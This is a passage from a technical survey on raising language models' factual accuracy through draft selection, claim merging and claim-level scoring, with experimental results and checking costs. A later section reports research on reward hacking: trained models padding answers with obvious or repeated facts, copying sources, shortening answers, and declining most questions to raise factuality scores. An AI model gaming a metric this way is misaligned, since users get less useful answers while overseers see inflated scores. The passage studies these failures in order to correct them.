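A system can use extra computation to sample several drafts instead of revising one. It can then return the draft with the best claim score, or merge the best claims from all the drafts into a new answer. Both methods need a verdict on each claim, which can come from a search or, without one, from counting how many of the other drafts agree.

Suppose that a model writes three short drafts about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, with these (invented) claims:

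| Claim | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Verdict after a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wind blew at about 40 miles per hour | Yes | | Yes | Supported |
| The wind blew at 120 miles per hour | | Yes | | Not supported |
| The side girders caught the wind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| Gusts in time with the bridge's natural swing broke it | Yes | | Yes | Not supported |
| A steady wind fed a twisting motion | | Yes | | Supported |
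| The bridge had opened four months earlier | | | Yes | Supported |

Draft 3 has the highest precision, 3/4 against 2/3 for the others, so selection returns it even though it gives the wrong cause. Merging the supported claims gives an answer with both the right wind speed and the right cause, which no single draft has. Keeping only the claims that at least two drafts share requires no searches, but it keeps the wrong cause and drops the right one, because only draft 2 mentioned the twisting.

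### Selecting a draft or merging the claims

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, compared selection with merging on the same drafts. Their method uses agreement alone:

1. The model writes ten drafts and lists the facts in each.
2. For each fact, the model reads every other draft in turn and judges whether the fact would be true if that draft were correct.
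3. The fact's endorsement score is the share of the other drafts that support it.
4. To select, the software returns the draft whose facts have the highest average score. To merge, it keeps the facts that reach a threshold, groups similar ones, takes one from each group, and has the model write a new answer with those facts in its prompt.

They tested this on biographies written by two Llama 2 models and scored the results with FACTSCORE. The scores are more convincing than FactCorrector's because the checker that scored the answers was not used to choose them.

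| Method | 7B model: precision | 7B model: facts | 70B model: precision | 70B model: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 53.2% | 16.8 | 63.1% | 20.0 |
| Model reads all the drafts and picks one | 53.5% | 15.9 | 61.6% | 20.4 |
| Select by endorsement | 58.2% | 15.9 | 66.5% | 19.4 |
| Merge endorsed facts | 67.7% | 14.9 | 73.1% | 18.3 |

Selection achieved about a third of the gain from merging. Multiplying precision by the number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts, and subtracting that from the total gives the unsupported ones. With the 7B model, unsupported facts per biography fell from about 7.9 to 6.7 with selection and to 4.8 with merging, while supported facts rose slightly in both cases. With the larger model, merging only two drafts raised precision to 70.4% and achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from merging ten. The smaller model kept improving as the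 number of drafts grew, but it tended to strongly endorse some false facts.

*Atomic Self-Consistency* reduces the number of comparisons by grouping the claims before judging them. In Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample 50 drafts.
2. Split every draft into sentences and treat each sentence as a claim.
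3. Cluster the sentences that have nearly the same meaning, using a small model that turns text into vectors. The longest sentence represents its cluster.
4. Drop clusters with fewer sentences than a threshold.
5. Have the model combine the remaining representatives into one answer.

They also ran a version that replaced step 4 with FACTSCORE, which kept a cluster if at least one of five retrieved Wikipedia passages supported its representative. ASQA is a set of ambiguous factual questions, each with several short reference answers. ELI5 has how, why and what questions from Reddit, each with three reference claims. The table gives the share of these reference answers and claims that ChatGPT's answers contained.

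| Method | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 37.1% | 18.7% |
| One draft, filtered by FACTSCORE | 36.8% | 18.7% |
| The most consistent of 50 drafts | 39.1% | 17.4% |
| Merged, clusters chosen by agreement | 44.1% | 21.4% |
| Merged, clusters chosen by FACTSCORE | 45.0% | 22.2% |

Filtering one draft couldn't raise these figures, because a filter only removes claims. Selecting a draft hardly changed them. Merging raised them, partly because the merged answers were 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as a single draft. Neither measure counts false statements against an answer, so the experiment shows that merging makes answers more complete, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

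The last two rows are the closest to a direct comparison between agreement and search, and the difference is small. FACTSCORE let through about twice as many clusters as agreement did on ASQA and more than three times as many on ELI5, but coverage rose by less than one point. Thirukovalluru and colleagues also calculated the highest possible score on ASQA from picking the best of the 50 drafts. Merging by agreement, which uses no search, almost matched that score, so even a perfect selector would have gained little over it.

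Asking a model to read all the drafts and choose one worked worse than counting. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues gave ChatGPT the list of drafts, it usually picked the first one.

### Merging the drafts while the model writes

Integrative Decoding avoids extracting claims altogether. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, let the drafts vote on each token of a new answer:

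1. The model writes k drafts.
2. The software builds k prompts. Each one contains the question, one of the drafts, and the question again with a request to answer it afresh.
3. The model processes all k prompts side by side. For the next token, each prompt yields a probability for every candidate token.
4. The software adds up the logarithms of these probabilities across the prompts, chooses the token with the highest total, and appends it to all k copies.
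5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the answer is complete.

In symbols, the next token is the y that maximises

log p(y | prompt 1, answer so far) + … + log p(y | prompt k, answer so far)

Suppose the model is about to write the wind speed in the new answer. When prompted with either draft 1 or draft 3, it gives "40" a probability of 0.8 and "120" a probability of 0.1. When prompted with draft 2, it gives them 0.3 and 0.6. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so "40" gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.19 and "120" gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006, and the model writes "40". The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't run on a service that returns only text.

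Cheng and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on two kinds of factual writing. One task was to list five achievements of a computer scientist. The other came from LongFact, whose answers often exceed a thousand tokens, and used F1@K with K = 128. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Method | Achievements: accuracy | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall at 128 | LongFact: F1@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
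| One draft | 26.6% | 90.0 | 70.7 | 78.8 |
| Model reads all the drafts and picks one | 27.9% | 89.7 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Self-endorsement, selecting | 32.8% | 92.5 | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Self-endorsement, merging | 34.5% | 91.8 | 47.7 | 62.0 |
| Integrative Decoding | 42.0% | 92.2 | 77.7 | 83.6 |

Merging endorsed facts had worked best on biographies, but it removed about a third of the true facts from the long answers, probably because the rewriting step condenses long material. Precision alone would not show this loss. Integrative Decoding writes a whole new answer instead of summarising a list, and it improved both precision and recall. Cheng and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, which may favour Integrative Decoding, their own method.

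The gains also vary by model. On the achievements task, Llama 3 gained 15.4 points, the figure given in the abstract, while Llama 2 gained 1.1 and a Mistral model 4.0. On LongFact, the three models gained 1.6 to 5.5 points of F1@128. According to Cheng and colleagues, the gains grow with the number of drafts.

### Sentence scores for X-ray reports

The largest selection experiment with sentence-level scores comes from medicine. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) used MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, to generate 128 reports for each X-ray. A small language model then estimated the probability that each sentence was correct, using the clinical background and the report's earlier sentences but not the X-ray. In a separate test, its judgments matched another program's labels for about 75% of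 sentences.

Thomas and colleagues tried two ways of turning sentence scores into a choice. The plain way returns the report with the highest average sentence score. The weighted way has more steps:

1. A labelling program, CheXbert, lists the conditions that each report finds.
2. The software groups reports with identical lists.
3. It adds up the scores of all the reports in each group.
4. It returns the highest-scoring report from the group with the largest total.

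They measured how well the chosen report agreed with a radiologist's on the conditions present (F1-CheXbert) and how similar its wording was overall (BERTScore).

| Choice among 128 reports | F1-CheXbert | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average sentence score | 0.308 | 0.858 |
| Weighted by group | 0.357 | 0.859 |

Compared with their baseline, Thomas and colleagues report that the weighted choice gave a relative gain of 7.4% in F1-CheXbert, which measures whether the right conditions were found, and 0.6% in BERTScore, which measures overall similarity. A measure of general similarity changes little when the diagnosis is different but most of the text is the same, so the small gain in BERTScore doesn't mean that the improvement is unimportant.

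Choosing the report with the highest average score out of 128 did badly, and may have been worse than not selecting at all. In another of Thomas and colleagues' tests, reports without any selection had an F1-CheXbert of 0.329. The average score was still useful for comparing different patients' reports. When they discarded the 10% with the lowest scores, the F1-CheXbert of the rest rose to 0.344. This fits the theoretical point that selection depends only on the correlation between score and quality among drafts of the same question. A verifier that can't see the image may learn which cases are difficult without being able to identify the correct report among 128 on one case.

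Weighting by group makes the choice largely a vote. A group of 40 reports with an average score of 0.7 totals 28, while a group of five with an average of 0.9 totals 4.5. The sentence scores matter mainly when two groups are similar in size, so most of the gain over the plain choice probably comes from agreement about the diagnosis.

### Few direct tests with search-based scores

Few published experiments sample several drafts, score each one with FACTSCORE, SAFE or VERISCORE, and return the highest-scoring draft. Thirukovalluru and colleagues used FACTSCORE to pick sentences for merging, and the other experiments above used agreement or a verifier without search. One reason may be the amount of checking required, because 16 drafts with 30 claims each need 480 verdicts for a single question. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents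 an algorithm for dividing a fixed checking budget among candidate answers.

Since 2025, most work has used claim checkers to measure answers or to train models. For example, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used VERISCORE to evaluate trained models, alongside a separate judge of helpfulness. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to choosing among drafts. They trained a claim-level evaluator, FENCE, and applied it to sets of candidate answers, but did so to build training data.

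Some conclusions about selection by claim score therefore rest on indirect evidence. The expectations that its gain flattens as N grows, and that a large N magnifies the checker's bias, come from the gain formula and from experiments on videos, programs and mathematics. The evidence that a claim score can steer a model towards better-supported answers comes from training studies such as that of Luo and colleagues. This evidence is indirect because training can teach a model to write in ways it seldom did before, whereas selection can only choose from what the unchanged model already writes.

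### Drafts that hardly differ

Choosing among drafts requires drafts that differ, but those from one model are often alike. Dadamy and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, sampled up to 64 answers to each of 250 prompts from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their software groups the answers by meaning and returns the most central answer of the largest group. On 50 mathematics problems, where it grouped final results instead of whole texts, accuracy rose by 10 to 29 points, depending on the model. On 120 open-ended prompts, the best gain was 0.30 points on a judge model's scale of 1 to 10, where differences below about 0.2 are noise.

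Nearly all 64 answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one group. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family gave equally uniform answers, but the version without instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, gave much more varied ones. Dadamy and Elafifi also raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The answers became more diverse, but quality fell by a net 0.64 points.

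Dadamy and Elafifi conclude that there was little to select from. That is true of voting on whole answers, but such a vote would also group together two answers about the bridge that differ only in the wind speed, and a claim checker could still tell them apart. The gains from merging endorsed facts in biographies depend on such differences. Dadamy and Elafifi's method also returns the most typical answer, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much a reliable checker could gain by looking for the best one.

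Before paying for more drafts, a developer can measure whether a scorer can tell them apart. *Thomson* describes a test for judge models used in training that would also suit choosing among drafts. The judge scores each draft several times, and the software compares how much average scores differ between drafts with how much repeated scores of the same draft differ. If the two are about equal, a single score is a poor basis for a choice. Thomson's developers used this ratio to reject judge settings whose apparent differences between drafts were mostly noise.

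### Mistakes that every draft repeats

Voting among drafts easily removes a mistake that appears in only one out of ten. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model repeats across drafts, which they call self-consistent errors. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models short questions on science and trivia, and for every wrong answer they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they counted the error as self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models grow, resampling therefore misses a larger share of their mistakes.

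Methods that rely on agreement between samples fail on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one (0.5 is guessing). For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on agreement scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Detectors trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.79 on the self-consistent errors, and adding the internal activity of a second model given the same answer raised this to 0.87.

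Voting can make matters worse. If a model makes a certain mistake in 60% of its drafts, a majority vote over 25 independent drafts is wrong about 85% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. Correlation between voters also limits their number. By the measure of how much the vote varies, n voters whose votes have a correlation of γ are worth

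n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on yes/no questions about facts, common sense, specialist knowledge and future events. They took 25 samples per question from each of five open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and tried five ways of combining them, including weighting by the models' stated confidence. None consistently beat a single sample. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Because they tested only yes/no questions, their results apply directly to single claims but only indirectly to whole reports.

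Having the same model judge an answer several times helps no more than having the same model write several drafts. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), models made four kinds of approve-or-reject decisions, including whether an answer was true or a plausible misconception. When the same model judged an item several times, its errors had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three such verdicts reduced the average loss by 0.001.

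Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 14B. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. The 87% covers only models that were already wrong and had just a few options to choose from.

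On the legal questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable checker that could look up the law would usually have had a correct answer to choose.

Selection cannot remove a mistake that every draft makes or fill a gap that they all share. If all three bridge drafts blamed gusts in time with the bridge's swing, each would lose the same credit for that claim, and their other claims would decide which one was selected. It therefore makes sense to use selection or merging for occasional mistakes, then revision for those that remain in the final text.

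### Thinking for longer

A model can also spend extra computation on reasoning before it writes a single answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested this by varying how long 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoned about three sets of factual questions. The models had no search, and the standard prompt asked them to answer only when sure and otherwise to say that they didn't know.

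For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy, and it often produced more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rise was 9 points for GPT-5 and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. One exception was GPT-5 on FRAMES, where the questions require combining several facts. Its accuracy rose 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but no further at high effort.

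Longer reasoning changed the number of errors mainly by changing the models' willingness to answer. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 after inventing supporting details. Where longer reasoning reduced errors, it did so mostly because the models declined more often. In 93.1% of the SimpleQA cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead of finding the right one.

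Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain the lack of progress with an argument from information theory. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. A model has only what it retained about them from training, and reasoning can process that information but not add to it. The same argument applies to voting and merging by agreement. Stronger models retain more facts, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

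Choosing among drafts is limited by what the model has stored, which can be more than it uses in a first draft, as the Chain-of-Verification experiments showed. Agreement among drafts can bring out this unused knowledge, which may be why it worked on biographies. If the model never learned a fact or learned it wrongly, only an outside source can supply the correction.

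## Experiments on what happens when the claim score becomes the target

A claim score can track quality well among ordinary answers and still fail once a system starts favouring high scores, because some poor answers score well and the system will tend to find them. Reinforcement learning is the most severe test of this, since it repeatedly makes a model more likely to write the kind of answers that a checker scores highly. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts, rewards the same faults, but training studies probably overstate how bad they would be among 8 or 16 drafts from an unchanged model.

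### Obvious and repeated facts

The simplest way to raise factual precision is to write things that nobody could get wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could score perfectly by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They then trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. One version wrote obvious facts, and the other repeated easy facts in different words.

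| Biographies | FACTSCORE | FACTSCORE with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's uninformative text scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. SAFE was no less vulnerable, scoring Mistral's obvious facts at 84.8% and its ordinary biographies at 61.7%. SAFE's relevance check doesn't filter out obvious facts, because a claim like "Biden is a human" is about Biden and so counts as relevant.

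Core is a repair that fits between splitting an answer and checking it:

1. The checker splits the answer into claims as usual.
2. A model estimates the probability P that each claim is true, given only statements that hold for almost any subject of that kind, such as "X is a person" or "X exists". The claim's weight is −log P. A claim with P = 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with P = 0.05 has a weight of 3.0.
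3. The software drops claims that follow from those general statements.
4. From the rest, it picks the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another.
5. The checker looks for evidence on that set only.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Core on biographies in which they had made about half of the supported facts false and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the altered version got a higher FACTSCORE than the original, but this never happened when Core was used. However, Core also lowered the score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. Those answers may have contained a lot of padding, or Core may have removed useful claims. No one labelled the claims by hand, so it is unclear which happened.

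A phrase with no facts in it can raise a score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six programs that score a summary against its source document. They added to the summaries either "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document. On four of the six programs, this raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting real errors did. MiniCheck's score for one claim, about "structural memory" in water, rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

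GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted to grade the summaries, was barely affected. These programs scored whole summaries, so the result applies less directly to a checker that splits the text first and would judge the empty sentence separately.

### Shorter answers and copied sentences

A model can also raise its precision by writing shorter answers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths and scored them with BAFE. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

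They tested three explanations. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones, so they made the first sentence of each biography false and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. Another was that a long preceding text makes a model less accurate, but a 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% precise whether it followed 100 words or 400.

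The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Four hundred words on one part of a person's life were 2 to 3 points less precise than 400 words divided between two parts (86.0% versus 88.3% for early life and career). This evidence is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues could not inspect what GPT-4o knew, and it comes from only that model.

The extra text was still mostly right. If claims grow in proportion to words, and a 500-word biography contains everything in the 100-word one, the added 400 words had a precision of about 89.5%. A system that selects by precision alone would discard all of the added text.

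In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions given retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. The last column is the share of the reference answers that the model's answers contained.

| Training | Reward | Text copied from passages | Words | Questions declined | Reference answers included |
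|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Copying raises the score because copied sentences are almost always supported. Before training, sentences Qwen wrote in its own words were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. Each time a penalty blocked one shortcut, the model switched to another. With the copying penalty, two thirds of its sentences became what Pham and colleagues call vacuous, meaning the checker accepted them based on the question alone, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

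### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a reward designed to block several of these exploits at once. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VERISCORE would accept nearly all of them. The final reward has three terms:

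reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μR

S is the number of claims that VERISCORE labels as supported, and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the results on six question sets. They ran VERISCORE with different models in training and in the final test, to reduce the risk of overfitting to one judge model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

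| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

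The main version, with precision and relevance, gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers to the original model's. The third row is the most useful for anyone who selects drafts by claim score. The model in that row beat the main version on both precision and supported claims, the two quantities that F1@K combines, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 37% of comparisons. The researchers found that it had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

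An answer can gain more from adding supported but irrelevant claims than it loses on the relevance term. With λ set to 0, a bridge answer with 9 of its 10 claims supported has a first term of 9/11 = 0.818. Adding fifteen supported facts about Washington State would raise this to 24/26 = 0.923, a gain slightly larger than the 0.1 it could lose on the relevance term.

The same project also came close to testing best-of-N selection. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled ten answers to each training question, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model on the selected answers. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, and the win rate was 51.0%. The sampled answers also included written reasoning, which may account for some of the gain in precision. A score that favours short drafts would be expected to reduce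 detail in this way.

All of these results rely on automatic scoring. The researchers give the cost of human checking as the reason they did none.

### Five methods rebuilt on one model

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FACTGRPO, and four others. FLAME trains on pairs of answers in which the one with higher precision is marked as preferred. FactAlign labels an answer good if its F1@100 is above the model's average, and also labels individual sentences. KnowRL and FAITH were trained on short questions, with rewards that depend on whether the model answers correctly or declines to answer.

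None of the five reproduced its published results in full. KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model gets less useful. On 500 short questions, the released KnowRL model correctly answered 5.7% of the questions it attempted, up from 2.0%. But it declined 93% of the questions, compared with 10% before, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reward gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 3p − 1, so declining earns more whenever p is below two thirds.

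Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and used VERISCORE to score the resulting models on biographies and on general factual requests. Columns marked "relevant" give precision after a judge model removed supported claims that didn't address the prompt.

| Method | Claims per biography | Biographies | Biographies, relevant | General requests | General requests, relevant |
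|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FACTGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote three words on average, compared with 274 for the untrained model. It learned to write such short answers from training data made of short reference answers. The only other significant gain was in FACTGRPO's F1@20 on biographies after the relevance filter, which was 0.342 compared with 0.325.

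For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of the biographies contained filler claims. On general requests, FACTGRPO's precision fell the most when the relevance filter was applied, going from the highest to joint lowest among the methods that wrote long answers. Its reward also rose with the number of filler claims. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one FACTGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The precision term scored this answer 0.93 out of 1, whereas an answer that only admitted ignorance, and so made no claims, would have scored 0.

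The training may not have caused the padding, because the untrained model padded its answers too. It wrote about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, compared with about 1.1 for FACTGRPO. On general requests, the figures were 4.0 for the untrained model and 4.4 for FACTGRPO.

FACTGRPO also had only 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and Amatya and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Precision rose by 1 to 3 points, roughly a tenth of the published gain. So the two studies don't contradict each other, and the failure to find an improvement is weak evidence of how the method would perform with full training. The wider comparison is similarly limited because it used one small model, one training run per method, and smaller budgets than the original papers.

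### Scoring choices that outweigh the training

Amatya and colleagues also checked the automatic scoring by hand. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VERISCORE matched their shared label on 84% of those. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. For instance, VERISCORE had extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them supported.

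Two annotators agreed with the relevance filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If the 55% holds across the whole set, the real drops in precision would be nearer 2 to 8 points than the measured 4 to 15. The sample was small, though, and the annotators had designed the study.

Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered the methods' precision and changed their ranking. Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FLAME and FACTGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and the difference was significant for FACTGRPO. Unstable claim extraction adds more noise.

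Even FACTGRPO's one small gain depended on K. When Amatya and colleagues added its second training run to the pool that determines K, the median number of claims per biography rose from 20 to 23, and the gain was no longer significant. An improvement of one or two points in a claim score therefore means little unless it holds up with other evidence and other values of K.

### What the repairs leave open

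Relevance filters and Core remove different kinds of padding. The table shows how each would probably treat four true sentences added to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge answer, which already gives the date of the collapse.

| Added sentence | Relevance filter | Core |
|---|---|---|
| The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a structure. | Keeps it | Drops it as obvious |
| The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in 1940. | Keeps it | Drops it as a repeat |
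| The capital of Washington State is Olympia. | Drops it | Keeps it |
| The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge cost over six million dollars. | Depends on how strictly the judge reads the question | Keeps it |

Core has an optional relevance check, so a checker can use both. Facts like the cost of the bridge would still get through, since they are informative and on the subject, even though they don't explain the collapse. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes scores that account for each claim's importance, which would address this if a model can judge importance reliably.

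Reporting the number of claims alongside precision immediately exposes a method like FAITH, but not padding, because filler raises both numbers. Fixing K in advance removes one source of instability, but other values of K would also be reasonable.

Some repairs change the reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a binary reward of 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so a model gains nothing by adding true filler to an answer that contains a mistake. Wrong claims in long answers by Qwen3-8B fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a reward based on VERISCORE. The score on a general test of instruction following fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the VERISCORE one.

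Like precision, the binary reward favours short answers, since fewer claims mean fewer chances of a contradiction. Chen and colleagues relied on a penalty for drifting from the original model to limit this, and they stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%. The reward also doesn't penalise invented details that no document mentions, since nothing contradicts them.

Pham and colleagues instead give credit sentence by sentence. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote most of it in its own words and the passages support it but the question alone doesn't. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported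 ones rose by 46%. Two judge models rated the answers about equal to the untrained models' and above those from the other training methods. People who labelled one model's answers found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. The trained models declined fewer questions, even among those that the passages didn't answer. The method also still counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing.

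*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for covering a checklist of facts, so that a model can't score well by leaving things out. The checklist comes from what the original model already expressed correctly, so training needs no searches, but the reward can't encourage a model to include facts that the original model never expressed correctly.

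## Measurements of cost and diminishing returns

Scoring an answer claim by claim usually takes far more time and money than writing it. A system that compares several drafts or checks every revision must repeat the scoring each time. Researchers have measured the cost and tested several ways to reduce it, though mostly on single claims or on tasks with short answers.

### The bill for one answer

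Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, counted the calls that VERISCORE makes. The average answer in their test had 14 sentences and 23 claims. For such an answer, VERISCORE made 14 model calls to extract the claims (one per sentence), 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims. Processing one answer took about 100 seconds, of which searching took 21 and the model calls 83.

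*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* also counts tokens and compares VERISCORE with FACTSCORE on the same 50 answers. Both checkers ran the same open 14-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100 processors and sent queries to a search engine.

| For one answer | FACTSCORE | VERISCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 52 | 33 |
| Input tokens | 56,000 | 334,000 |
| Output tokens | 5,900 | 3,400 |
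| Time, one call after another | 198 seconds | 235 seconds |
| Time, up to 100 calls at once | 10.6 seconds | 10.9 seconds |

FACTSCORE splits sentences more finely, so it searches more often. VERISCORE uses six times as much input because its prompts are longer. Its input is about 10,000 tokens per claim, but Rajendhran and colleagues found that all the search snippets for an answer total only about 4,000 tokens. So most of the input is probably the same instructions and worked examples, sent again with every call. Some providers charge less for repeated input.

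Running the calls in parallel cuts VERISCORE's time from nearly four minutes to 11 seconds, but it uses just as many searches and tokens. The delay is harder to avoid when many answers need scoring together. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model took 35 seconds to write its answers, and scoring them with FACTSCORE took 1,056 seconds.

The same project's checklist reward needs no searches and only about 1,500 input tokens per answer. Preparing the checklists and training the scoring models took about 20 hours on four processors. This work is worthwhile for a fixed set of training questions, but a question that a user has just asked has no checklist.

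### Prices for writing and checking

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, estimated the cost of both writing and checking misleading articles. To test how much work such articles create for fact-checkers, they had seven leading models write misleading articles of 200 to 400 words. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then split each article into 10 to 20 claims and checked them on the web. The researchers assumed prices of 2.5 cents per search, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

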